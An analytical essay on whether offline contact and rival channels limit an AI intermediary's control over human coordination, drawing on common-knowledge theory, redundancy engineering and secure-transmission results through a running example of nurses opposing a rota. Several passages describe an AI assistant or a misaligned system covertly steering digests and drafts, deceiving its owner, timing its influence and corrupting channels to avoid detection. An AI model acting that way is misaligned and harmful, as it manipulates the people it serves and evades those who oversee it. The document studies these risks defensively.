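# Offline contact and competing channels as limits on AI control over human coordination

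## What it would mean for an AI intermediary to control coordination

People coordinate when they act together because each expects enough of the others to act, as in a strike, a boycott or a town's move to a new messaging service. To form these expectations, people have to hear from one another, and AI systems now handle part of what they hear. An intermediary is a system or company that carries, filters, summarises, translates or writes messages between people. If one AI system, or one company's AI, were the intermediary for most of a society's communication, it might shape what people manage to do together without giving anyone an order. How far it could do so depends on whether people can also meet in person, telephone each other, use a competing AI or consult a written record.

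### Coordination and common knowledge

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) describes a coordination problem as a situation in which each person wants to join an action only if others join too. His example is a protest against a government, which people will attend if they expect a crowd large enough to make arrests unlikely. Telling everyone the time and place is not enough. Each person must also know that the others got the message and, because they have the same doubt about her, that they know she got it. The message must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

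The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes common knowledge from mutual knowledge, where everyone knows something but may not know that anyone else does. For example, every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while thinking she is the only one who does. If one student says it aloud, they all learn nothing new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge and the class can act on it together.

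Chwe shows that coordination can fail even when every message arrives. Two co-workers are riding home at opposite ends of a packed bus when a friend outside shouts an invitation for them both to come for a drink. Each cares mainly about the other's company. Both hear the shout, but one cannot tell whether the other did, so he stays on the bus. People do not reason through endless layers of "she knows that he knows", and philosophers have worked out weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, that require less reasoning. For most purposes, a firm, shared expectation is enough. Such expectations are also worth money. Chwe finds that television networks seem able to charge advertisers more per viewer for popular programmes, and he attributes this to each viewer knowing that many others are watching.

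Suppose 400 nurses at three hospitals are deciding whether to oppose a new rota, and one AI assistant summarises their messages, drafts their replies and arranges their meetings. Of these nurses, 240 would sign a joint refusal, each on condition that at least 150 others sign. If all this were common knowledge, the 240 could sign with confidence. But if the assistant's daily digests lead each nurse to think that only about 100 colleagues are willing, nobody signs. The assistant has made support look weaker than it is without forging anything or changing any nurse's opinion of the rota, and the lack of signatures then seems to confirm the digests.

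This can happen even when the digests are accurate. A nurse who reads the true figure of 240 in a private digest still does not know what figure her colleagues read in theirs, so she is in the same position as the man on the bus. Posting the number on a ward noticeboard would do more to help the nurses coordinate, because those who stop to read it see others reading it.

### Where an AI can stand between two people

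Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which an intelligent agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. This definition covers drafting well, but it fits less well with systems that affect what people receive or whether they meet at all. Those effects matter just as much for coordination.

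When an assistant ranks messages, their order largely determines what a nurse learns if she has forty waiting and five minutes to read. If it summarises them, she may never open the originals, and a line such as "colleagues have mixed views" can stand for thirty flat refusals and two indifferent replies. An assistant that drafts messages can turn "I won't work this" into "I have some concerns about the new pattern", which a tired nurse may send unchanged. A translation can soften a refusal in the same way for a reader who cannot check the original. Without changing any text, an assistant that schedules separate meetings at three hospitals instead of one joint meeting leaves every nurse guessing about the other two sites. Assistants may also act as agents, so that a colleague's assistant asks whether a nurse would sign and her own replies that she is undecided, without either woman seeing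 the exchange.

Several of these functions have already reached very large audiences. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) lists a LinkedIn tool that improved users' posts for more than two years before the company withdrew it, YouTube's video summaries, and a button on X that has the chatbot Grok explain other people's posts.

### Blocking and steering

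Blocking means stopping a message or closing a channel, and the people affected can usually notice it. If the assistant refused every message containing the word "rota", the nurses would find out within a shift, and the refusal would become shared knowledge among them. Steering means changing which messages people see, when they see them and how they are worded, while the channel seems to work normally. Chwe observes that censors typically crack down hardest on public communication, as one would expect if they fear common knowledge. An intermediary that steers could get a similar result by replacing a public notice with 400 private digests, and nobody could complain that information was missing.

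An AI intermediary can steer people without making false statements, or even intending to steer. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models human-written texts on contested topics and told them to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The edits shifted the opinions expressed in consistent directions. When improving posts originally written for Twitter, one of Google's Gemma models moved them towards "in favour" on every topic tested except atheism, where it moved them towards "against".

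A small tilt can grow as it passes from person to person. In the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues built, each person repeatedly averages her own starting opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions she perceives in her neighbours, with weight 1 − λ. The AI sits in between and turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position that the AI treats as neutral and m, a number below 1, is the share of the original that survives. The effect is that of an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everybody and never changes its mind. If all people are equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion ends up displaced by the bias of a single round of editing multiplied by

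(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is almost 3. Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5 and the AI's neutral point is 0.7. One round of edits moves the average only to 0.52, but over repeated rounds it settles near 0.56. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That upper-end figure depends on invented starting opinions and on simulated users who never compare an edited post with what its author meant. The simulations also model people's opinions on an issue, whereas the nurses have already made up their minds about the rota and the assistant distorts their estimates of one another's views. The same edits could plausibly distort those estimates too, since readers judge the strength of support from the strength of the wording.

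There is more direct evidence for summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 language models as summarisers of public opinion. When the models summarised 1,000 opinions on a question about tariffs, they represented the views of people who considered themselves a minority less well than everyone else's, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was about 0.02 on an open-ended question about AI. Randomly chosen groups showed almost no gap, so group size does not explain the result. The scores come from a trained judging model that agrees only moderately with human raters, and a gap of this size would rarely change a reader's overall picture. It could still matter in a close case. If the nurses had 240 co-signers and needed 230, a slight undercount in the digests would be enough to make them think they had too few, whereas the digests would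 have to be badly wrong to have that effect if they needed only 150.

An owner can also introduce a tilt deliberately. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt X's explanation feature from its published instructions and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's explanations supported the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed a single guideline, which told the model to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant. The sample is small and covers one topic, and another AI model did the classifying, but the result suggests that an owner can introduce a tilt by changing one line of instructions, which in this case was public.

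An AI intermediary can have some influence over coordination even if it forwards every message unaltered. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two workers who communicate only through an AI that shares their firm's objective. Before anything is known about the project, the firm commits to a rule for how precisely the AI will announce the project's overall state. The AI then observes that state and announces it according to the rule. The workers report their local conditions and preferences, the AI forwards both reports unchanged, and each worker chooses what to do. The announcement affects what the workers report. When they expect high stakes, a worker with moderate preferences gains by claiming stronger ones, so reports about preferences become less informative. The firm can therefore influence the conversation by choosing how precise the announcement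 will be. The firm's best policy can leave both workers worse off than if they had talked directly with no project information, because they value accommodating each other's preferences more than the firm does. This is a theoretical result about two people. Sinchaisri and Wang note that a human go-between with the same information and powers of commitment could do the same, but an AI could do it for every team in a company at once.

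### Gradual disempowerment, and a single hand on the channel

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the broadest statement of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. On their account, these systems serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people direct them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and police, for example, cannot ignore them altogether. As AI takes over human labour and thinking, that dependence weakens, and so do the open forms of influence.

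Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to organise against their loss of influence, even if they see it coming, because pressure on one social system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing law and opinion, and AI may give states a hold over culture and behaviour that makes it harder for citizens to coordinate. They also foresee people meeting culture through AI intermediaries that "curate, interpret, and personalize content", with abstaining becoming harder as more people take part. Ordinary incentives could bring this about without anyone planning it. They place these intermediaries in a scenario of relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while their share of influence shrinks, and they do not regard that outcome as obviously bad in itself. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle even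 to meet basic needs. They claim only that coordination might become more difficult. One way that could happen is through effects on common knowledge.

A single owner or a single misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could steer people more consistently than many assistants with unrelated quirks. Those assistants would push different groups in different directions, and some of the pushes would cancel out. A single owner or system can push every group the same way and can wait until the week of the vote to do it. It can also be accurate about everything else, so that people still trust it on the few occasions when it steers them. But one discovery would discredit the whole arrangement, and there would be one party to sue or one system to switch off.

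An owner's control might be discovered because employees talk, but a misaligned system might deceive its owner too, making even the company's honest assurances unreliable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also separates misalignment from human misuse, in which the system may work exactly as intended, and from slowly accumulating dependence. For the nurses, though, the digest reads the same whether the hospitals' management arranged the tilt or the assistant developed it in training, so a talk in the car park that would expose it in one case would also expose it in the other.

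### The reply in five premises

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work to AI is not in itself disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A common reply to the worry about intermediaries makes a similar point about communication, that the nurses can always talk to each other some other way. This reply rests on five premises.

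1. Control over coordination fails if people can compare notes outside the intermediary.
2. People have other channels: they can meet, telephone, ask a rival company's AI or look up a record.
3. Those channels are independent. The intermediary cannot read, alter or stop them, and they do not fail for the same reason as the main channel or as one another.
4. People use them when it matters.
5. The channels remain available as more communication moves onto AI platforms.

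The second premise is the easiest to grant, at least today, and it gives the reply much of its appeal. The first needs more care than it usually gets. If two nurses meet on the stairs and find that both would refuse the rota, they learn something their digests obscured, but the group of 240 does not. To undo the steering, the comparison has to spread until each nurse willing to refuse expects enough others to do the same, which is a much larger task than detecting the steering. The fourth premise is awkward because people turn to another channel when they suspect the one they have, and steering gives them little cause for suspicion. A nurse who believes that hardly anyone shares her view also has a reason not to call the others.

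If any premise fails, the reply is weaker, but the intermediary does not necessarily have full control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that it is "not a binary state". Control can differ between people and between levels, so the nurses might lose all say over the rota but keep it over their pay. Staying in control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and the assistant damages only the nurses' sensing. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a summariser that accidentally undercounts objectors would thwart the nurses without advancing anyone's plan.

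An alternative channel can therefore limit control without ending it. It may only delay the intermediary's success, or it may inform the nurses too late. If the rota takes effect on Monday, nurses who learn the true count on Tuesday can use it only in the next dispute. The channel may also make steering harder, because whoever steers must slant the digests more cautiously or interfere with telephone calls as well. Or it may expose the steering afterwards, which matters to an owner who could lose a reputation or a licence.

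A channel may help people even when nobody uses it. Sinchaisri and Wang consider a variant of their model in which workers can refuse the AI and rely on direct exchange instead. If the workers would otherwise be better off with direct exchange, the firm has to change what it discloses until they are at least as well off with the AI. But the workers in the model know the firm's disclosure policy before they decide. The nurses don't know what their assistant's policy is, so they cannot tell when they would be better off refusing it.

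## When a second channel is independent

People usually defend the third premise of the reply, that their other channels are independent, by counting those channels. A nurse who distrusts her hospital's assistant still has five alternatives: email, a messaging app, her mobile, a landline on the ward and a noticeboard. But suppose the assistant also sorts her email and summarises the messaging app, and one company runs both the mobile network and the landline. She then has only two independent alternatives for checking the assistant, the telephone company's services and the noticeboard.

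### Landau's case for duplication

Engineers have long held that several unreliable channels can together form a reliable one, and the political scientist Martin Landau brought this idea into the study of government in 1969. Landau began with an emergency landing he had experienced as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". Administrators of his day wanted to eliminate every overlapping office and programme, and he thought they were removing what made organisations safe.

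Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes the core of Landau's argument. Landau relied on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts, provided it has enough spares. Each added spare cuts the chance of total failure by a constant factor, so a few spares make a system much safer. fs.blog quotes an example about car brakes from Jonathan Bendor, who later developed the argument for government agencies. If a braking circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three fail together one time in a thousand.

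Landau also argued that duplication lets people discover mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him as writing that "error could not be detected" in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". This matters more to the nurses than spare capacity does, because their assistant delivers messages perfectly well but the content of those messages is the problem. However, Landau wanted competing strategies to run separately, because people can't tell which of two things is wrong by comparing them if the two influence each other.

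### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, examined what happens when that condition fails. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and experts pressed for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways this could happen: an added component can bring down all the others, people make less effort when they know somebody else is also on watch, and people who feel protected take more risks.

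Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, illustrates the first danger with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Four engines are much less likely than two to stop all at once, but they offer twice as many chances of an explosion. On these figures, the aircraft is lost on about 2.8% of flights with two engines and about 3.9% with four. A second messaging group carries a similar risk for the nurses. It gives them another way to reach each other, but a management informer could also join it, or someone could post a forged announcement there.

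Overconfidence affects what people believe as well as what they do. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Jakarta. Downer recounts that the aviation industry had thought such a failure so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as a faulty instrument. Similarly, a nurse who trusts her sources because there are three of them may dismiss a colleague's higher figure as gossip if all three put support at about 100.

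Sagan's argument shows that redundancy can backfire, but not how often. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data existed on the strength of these effects and that the conclusions depend heavily on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each further guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everybody's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the collapse disappeared. He also pointed out that one traitor is a disaster among five guards facing three attackers but hardly matters among twenty.

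Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's mechanisms into a computer simulation. Traitors in the guard force made security fall after an initial rise, and shirking made the fall worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause a fall. The result depends on the model's assumption that the number of guards grows while the capacity to vet and supervise them stays the same. For people adding channels, this suggests that the number worth having is limited by the number they can monitor.

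### What a shared cause costs

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or dependency disables several supposedly separate components at once. Their usual way of allowing for it is the beta-factor model. Suppose there are n channels, each of which fails with probability q, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that hits every channel. The probability that all of them fail is then roughly

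βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes every channel fail, and the second is the chance that all n channels fail at the same time from separate causes. For Bendor's three brakes, q = 0.1 and n = 3, so the chance of total failure is 0.001 if the brakes are fully independent. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), the chance rises to 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011, which is eleven times as high.

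| Number of channels | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 |

Adding channels after the third brings almost no benefit, because the term βq does not depend on n, the number of channels. Someone with three channels would gain more by halving the fraction of failures the channels share, which lowers the chance of losing all three to about 0.006, than by adding seven more channels of the same sort. The lecture slides *Common Cause Failures* (2005) show the same effect with more reliable components. When ten components each fail one time in a hundred, making just 1% of failures common raises the chance of losing all ten from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴.

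Unchecked estimates of β tend to be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed values of β between 11% and 20% for valves, detectors and similar equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. Some installations had no common failures in equipment groups where others had many. These percentages do not apply to telephones and messaging apps, but estimates for those are probably too low as well, since people rarely know what their channels have in common until the shared part fails.

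A fault does more damage when nobody notices it. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) presents formulas from an international safety standard in which a shared fault that the system detects counts only for the time it takes to restore service. An undetected one counts, on average, for half the interval between tests plus the repair time. If engineers test once a year, half the interval is six months. Blocking resembles a detected fault, whereas steering resembles an undetected one and lasts until somebody compares the digests with another source.

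Backups also tend to be designed to take over when the main system goes silent. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, pitched upwards by itself because of a faulty accelerometer. The instrument had a backup, Downer explains, but its designers had assumed that a broken unit would put out zero volts, and this one put out a high voltage. People use their telephones as a backup in much the same way, calling when messages stop arriving. A steered channel keeps delivering messages, so it doesn't prompt them to call.

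### Dependencies that nobody had counted

On 8 July 2022, a faulty update to the core network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Engineers had removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers, and the excess overloaded them. Rogers ran its mobile and fixed-line services over the same core, so households that bought their mobile, home telephone and internet from the company lost all three together. Debit card payments also failed across the country, because the payment network Interac depended on Rogers. Many customers could not reach emergency services through a competitor's network, because the Rogers masts were still transmitting and phones stayed attached to them instead of switching to a working network.

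Buying services from different companies would have protected that household against the Rogers outage, though it still could not have phoned a relative who had only Rogers. Using different companies does not always protect against the failure of a supplier they share. On 18 November 2025 an error at Cloudflare, whose servers sit between millions of websites and their visitors, disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and the social network X for several hours. A change to a database had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's machines use to recognise automated traffic, and the software that read the file crashed. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that morning, and then to X to ask what was happening, could have found all three disrupted by the same error.

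Cloud companies depend on redundancy. Brooker (2023) describes how quickly a cluster of mediocre machines becomes more reliable than a single excellent one, provided the machines fail independently. Machines that run the same software can fail together. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket's main guidance computer and its backup both shut down because a number was too large for the software they shared. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about institutions that share AI models, and even rival models can make the same mistakes.

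Engineers respond by making the backups different, which Downer calls design diversity. In the experiments he reviews, diverse backups were safer than identical ones but less safe than fully independent ones would have been. Separate teams with the same training tend to arrive at similar designs, and different designs still have to work in the same weather. Giving each component a different kind of input is more thorough. For example, US Navy navigators compare a satellite position with the bearings of landmarks on shore, and few faults could shift both by the same amount. For the nurses, a show of hands in the canteen differs from the digest in its kind of input much more than a second summarising app does.

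### Tampering on purpose

The failures at Rogers and Cloudflare were accidents, and the beta-factor model treats all failures as random. But some interference is deliberate, as when Iran's government cut its population off in 2026. An owner who wants to mislead the nurses can choose the moment and tamper with every channel under its control at once, so it can make β for those channels as high as it likes. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, made a comparable change to Landau's problem by giving the duplicate agencies their own aims, which may be opposed to those of the politician who set them up. Probabilities of failure are of little use against a deliberate opponent, and it is more useful to ask how many channels the opponent could have reached.

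Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork, Orli Waarts and Moti Yung studied that question in 1993 for computer networks in which an adversary controls some of the machines. Suppose a sender sends the same message along several separate paths, and the adversary can alter the messages on up to t of them.

With t + 1 paths, at least one is honest, so if all the copies agree, they must be true. If they disagree, the recipient knows that somebody has tampered, though she may not know which copy to believe.

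With 2t + 1 paths, at least t + 1 are honest, so honest copies are always the majority and the recipient can recover the message by taking the version that arrives most often. But 2t paths are too few, because the copies can split evenly between a true figure and a false one. The recipient can't tell which is true, since the split would look the same if the two figures were swapped.

When t = 1, the owner can corrupt one path. Suppose Amira, a nurse at one hospital, wants to tell Beth at another that 240 colleagues would refuse the rota. She sends the number through the assistant and also telephones. If the assistant changes the figure to 100, Beth knows that one of the two figures is wrong but not which, so she can't act on either. If the owner only wanted to stop her from signing, confusing her works nearly as well as deceiving her. If Amira also sends a note with a porter, Beth receives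 240 twice and 100 once, and can believe 240. But if the owner could corrupt two of the three paths, it could make both carry 100, and Beth would follow the majority and believe the wrong figure with more confidence than before. She would need five paths to be safe against two corrupted ones.

Nurses who want to hide the message from management as well as protect it from alteration may need more paths. *Security of Trusted Repeater Quantum Key Distribution Networks* (2009) gives the numbers for three corrupted nodes as seven paths if messages can travel both ways and ten if they can travel only from sender to recipient. The one-way rule is 3t + 1, where t is the number of corrupted nodes, so one corrupted node requires four paths. Amira can treat her number as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, pick the slope at random, and send a different point from the rest of the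 line along each path. Anyone who intercepts a single point learns nothing about the number, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. If someone alters one of the four points, the other three still lie on a line, and Beth can find the number where that line crosses the axis. If Amira sent only three points and someone altered one, the three would no longer lie on a single line, and Beth could not tell which was false.

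It therefore helps if the recipient can reply. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited* proves that paths from the recipient to the sender can replace some of the outgoing ones, if both sides accept a small chance that the message does not get through correctly. Two paths out and one back are enough against one corrupted path. This favours any channel on which Beth can ask Amira to repeat the figure over a bulletin that she can only read.

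These results rest on assumptions that are easier to satisfy on paper than in practice. The paths must be disjoint, meaning that no company, machine or person handles the message on more than one of them. Two apps that run on one cloud provider count as a single path if that provider can alter what they carry. The limit t is a guess about the opponent's reach, and Beth cannot check it from her messages. She also has to know that the telephone call came from Amira. The copies must be precise enough to compare. "240" and "100" plainly conflict, but "a lot of us are unhappy" and "there are some concerns" could both be honest reports of the same meeting.

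At least one person must also compare the two channels. If the assistant misleads all 400 nurses and each independently has a 1% chance of checking her digest against another source, the chance that nobody checks is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. The shirking Sagan describes can raise this figure. If each nurse assumes that a colleague has already checked, and her own chance of checking drops to 0.1%, the chance that nobody checks rises to 67%. An owner can make a check even less likely by misleading only the nurses who seem least likely to do one.

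### When every path ends at the same assistant

The assumption that both endpoints are honest creates the hardest case for the reply. Suppose Amira sends the figure to Beth by email, text message, messaging app, voicemail and a photograph of the noticeboard. A different company carries each message, and none of them tampers with it. Beth, just off a night shift, asks her assistant what people are saying about the rota. The assistant reads the email, the text and the app message, transcribes the voicemail, interprets the photograph and tells her that about 100 colleagues would refuse.

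The assistant received five unaltered copies, but Beth received only one report. The majority rule would not help her even with fifty paths, because the assistant takes the vote. Encryption would not help either, since it protects messages on their way to her phone, and the assistant reads them after they arrive.

Engineers meet the same difficulty in the device that decides which of several components to trust. McCormack, in *Rechtin on Ultraquality*, notes that unless this device is at least as reliable as the redundant set it manages, its failure rate determines that of the whole system. With the three channels in the table and β = 0.1, all three fail about 1% of the time. If the reader at the end misreports 5% of the time, Beth is misinformed or uninformed about 6% of the time, and perfect channels would only reduce that to 5%. Downer explains that duplicating the device doesn't solve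 the problem, because something would then have to decide between the duplicates. Engineers often leave the decision to a person, such as a pilot. In the nurses' case, Beth would open the messages herself.

The sender's end has the same weakness. If an assistant softens Amira's refusal before she sends it through five channels, all five copies will match, so even a careful comparison will seem to confirm the softened version.

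An assistant can have this effect on a group without reading for everybody. Each of the 240 willing nurses will sign only if at least 150 others do. If 60% of them rely on the assistant's digest, only 96 learn the true figure for themselves, which is too few to go ahead even if they find one another. Without the digest readers, the refusal can succeed only if at least 151 nurses read for themselves and know that the others do. On these numbers, an assistant used by about 38% of the willing nurses is enough to stop the refusal. The nurses who read the originals could still tell the rest, provided they do so through a channel that the assistant does not summarise.

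### A test of independence

Four questions about a proposed second channel bring out most of these problems.

1. **Who carries it?** The answer has to include the companies behind the one whose name is on the bill. Two services that share a core network or a cloud provider can fail together, and if the intermediary owns or can instruct that supplier, it can tamper with both.
2. **Who interprets it?** If an assistant summarises, translates, transcribes or ranks what arrives, or redrafts what leaves, then its owner is on the channel whoever carries it.
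3. **Who powers it?** A mobile mast, a home router and an office switchboard may all depend on one electricity supply, and their batteries may run down within hours of each other. This question matters mostly for accidents and for blocking, since a power cut cannot change a number from 240 to 100.
4. **Who can impersonate a party to it?** A channel that nobody can intercept is still unsafe if somebody else can open a conversation on it in Amira's name. The intermediary is well placed to do this when it has years of her messages to imitate.

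The answers to these questions depend on which channel people want the second one to check. A second messaging app from another company may work well if the nurses' usual app goes down, but it won't expose a slanted digest if the same assistant reads both apps. The ward noticeboard needs no carrier and no electricity except for the lights, and the nurses read it themselves, but anybody with a printer can post a notice in the union's name.

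## Face-to-face talk

A face-to-face conversation does well on all four questions. No company carries it, no assistant rewords it, and it needs no electricity. Impersonation is also hard, since a program that can imitate Amira in a text can't pass for her in person. Beth can also interrupt, ask where the figure of 240 came from, and watch Amira's face while she answers.

Meeting in person still has weaknesses. Nurses at one hospital know few of the staff at the other two by sight, so a stranger who claims to speak for those staff needs somebody to vouch for her. An informer could attend. People also have to know when and where to meet. If the assistant keeps everybody's calendar, the nurses may need its help to arrange a meeting intended to bypass it. They can avoid this by using an occasion that already exists, such as the handover between shifts.

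### What a gathering adds

At a gathering, people learn what others think and also see who else is listening. Chwe uses this to explain why people in very different societies have met in circles, as in the kivas (ritual rooms) of the prehistoric American Southwest, the seating in some American city halls, and the festivals of the French Revolution. In an inward-facing circle, each person can see that the others are paying attention. Chwe explains group dancing similarly. A dancer whose attention wanders spoils the pattern at once, so while the pattern holds, everyone knows that everyone is following.

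Experiments suggest that people treat public information differently from information they receive privately. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a possibly higher one, which they would receive only if the partner made the same choice. More of them chose to work with the partner when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger told both, or when each partner found out separately.

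*Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes a field experiment with a similar result. Eric Arias, a political scientist, tested an audio soap opera opposing violence against women in San Bartolomé Quialana, a rural community in Mexico. People who listened at home on a CD player showed no significant change in attitude, but the program had an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings. The experiment covered only one village, and a loudspeaker broadcast doesn't involve conversation, so the result is better evidence about publicity than about meeting in person.

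People who meet can also commit themselves in front of each other. Chwe draws on the political scientist Gerry Mackie's account of how footbinding ended in China. A family could not easily give up the practice alone, because a daughter with unbound feet would struggle to find a husband while other families still bound their daughters' feet. Campaigners founded societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom had lasted more than 1,000 years and collapsed within a generation. A show of hands against the rota would be a much smaller pledge, but it would also let each nurse see that she would not be acting alone.

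### How much talking helps people cooperate

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) is the best-known summary of the laboratory evidence. In a social dilemma, each person gains by holding back, although everyone would be better off if all contributed. The paper is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. It uses 45 estimates of how much communication increases cooperation, each expressed as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

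Communication had a large overall effect on cooperation (d = 1.01). The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who talked face to face cooperated more than about 89% of those who could not communicate, and the average person who used written messages cooperated more than about 68% of them. Communication helped more in larger groups than in smaller ones.

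Some of the gap between talk and writing may come from other differences between the experiments. The nurses' problem also differs from a social dilemma, because a willing nurse wants to refuse the rota as long as enough others do. She therefore has less reason to promise support and then withhold it. Talking should help her at least as much as it helps people in a social dilemma, but Balliet's figures do not measure that.

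He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, later tested why talking increases cooperation. In their experiment, face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They considered three explanations: talking makes people feel closer, it lets them make promises they would rather not break, and it lets them judge whether the other person is likely to cooperate. They attributed roughly 74% of the increase to the third.

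That benefit is hard to pass on. Beth watched Amira speak, so she can judge whether Amira will really sign. If Beth tells Carol about it, Carol can judge Beth, but she learns much less about Amira and nothing directly about the other 238.

### How far word of mouth reaches

Suppose one person has a piece of news. In each round, everyone who has just heard it meets eight others and tells a quarter of them, so each tells two new people and the number of new hearers doubles. If each person tells r new people, round n reaches rⁿ new people. With r = 2, round 23 reaches about 8.4 million new people. Those 23 rounds take just over three weeks if each lasts a day, and more than five months if each lasts a week.

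Mistakes build up as a message is retold. If each retelling is accurate 95% of the time, the share of chains still intact after n retellings is 0.95ⁿ, or about 31% after 23 rounds. More than two-thirds of the people reached in that round would hear an altered version.

The number of rounds depends heavily on how many people each person meets.

| Contact per round | New people each person tells | Rounds to reach 8 million | Chains still accurate by then |
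|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people | 2 | 23 | 31% |
| 22% fewer | 1.56 | 36 | 16% |
| 42% fewer | 1.17 | 103 | 0.5% |
| 50% fewer | 1 | Spread stalls | n/a |

Halving contact stops the growth, because each hearer then tells only one other person. If contact falls further, the news dies out.

This model leaves out overlapping circles of friends. Amira's friends mostly know each other, so some of the eight people each of them meets will have heard already, and the news will travel more slowly than the table suggests. But Chwe points out that close-knit networks are often better at organising joint action, despite spreading news slowly. People in such a network are more likely to know what their friends know, so the overlap helps to create common knowledge.

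The model also leaves out mass meetings, which shorten the chains. If every hearer could address a meeting of 200 people who had not yet heard, three rounds would reach 8 million, and 86% of the chains would still be accurate. Hardly anyone can gather an audience that size, but unions, churches and political parties get part of the benefit by sending the same speaker or delegate to many meetings. Large crowds have gathered without much help from the internet. Chwe and his colleagues surveyed 876 of the roughly half a million people who marched for immigrants' rights in Los Angeles on 1 May 2006, and only 19% had found out about the march online. The other 81% did not necessarily hear from friends, because broadcasters and organisations can also publicise a march.

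### What retelling does to a message

The model assumes 95% accuracy, but people in experiments lose much more than 5% when they pass on detailed information. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, set up 15 chains of people and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person in a chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, and then discussed it freely with the second, who talked to the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 items of information through them.

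In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 items. Thirteen of them reached the next conversation, and three survived to the end, all distorted. Across the chains, losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about 20% of items per retelling. At that rate, an item would have a 21% chance of surviving seven retellings and a 0.6% chance of surviving 23. The claim "240 of us would refuse" should last longer because it is short and the nurses care about the answer, whereas each item in the chains was one of dozens of details about a chemical that hardly any participant had heard of. But 95% is still an assumption, and a fairly generous one for the retelling of a number.

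The chains also grew less alike. When Moussaïd and colleagues compared them in pairs, on average 53% of the items in one chain were missing from the other at the first conversation, and 87% by the tenth. If word of the rota spread separately through three hospitals, nurses who later compared what they had heard might find three different stories and conclude that none was reliable.

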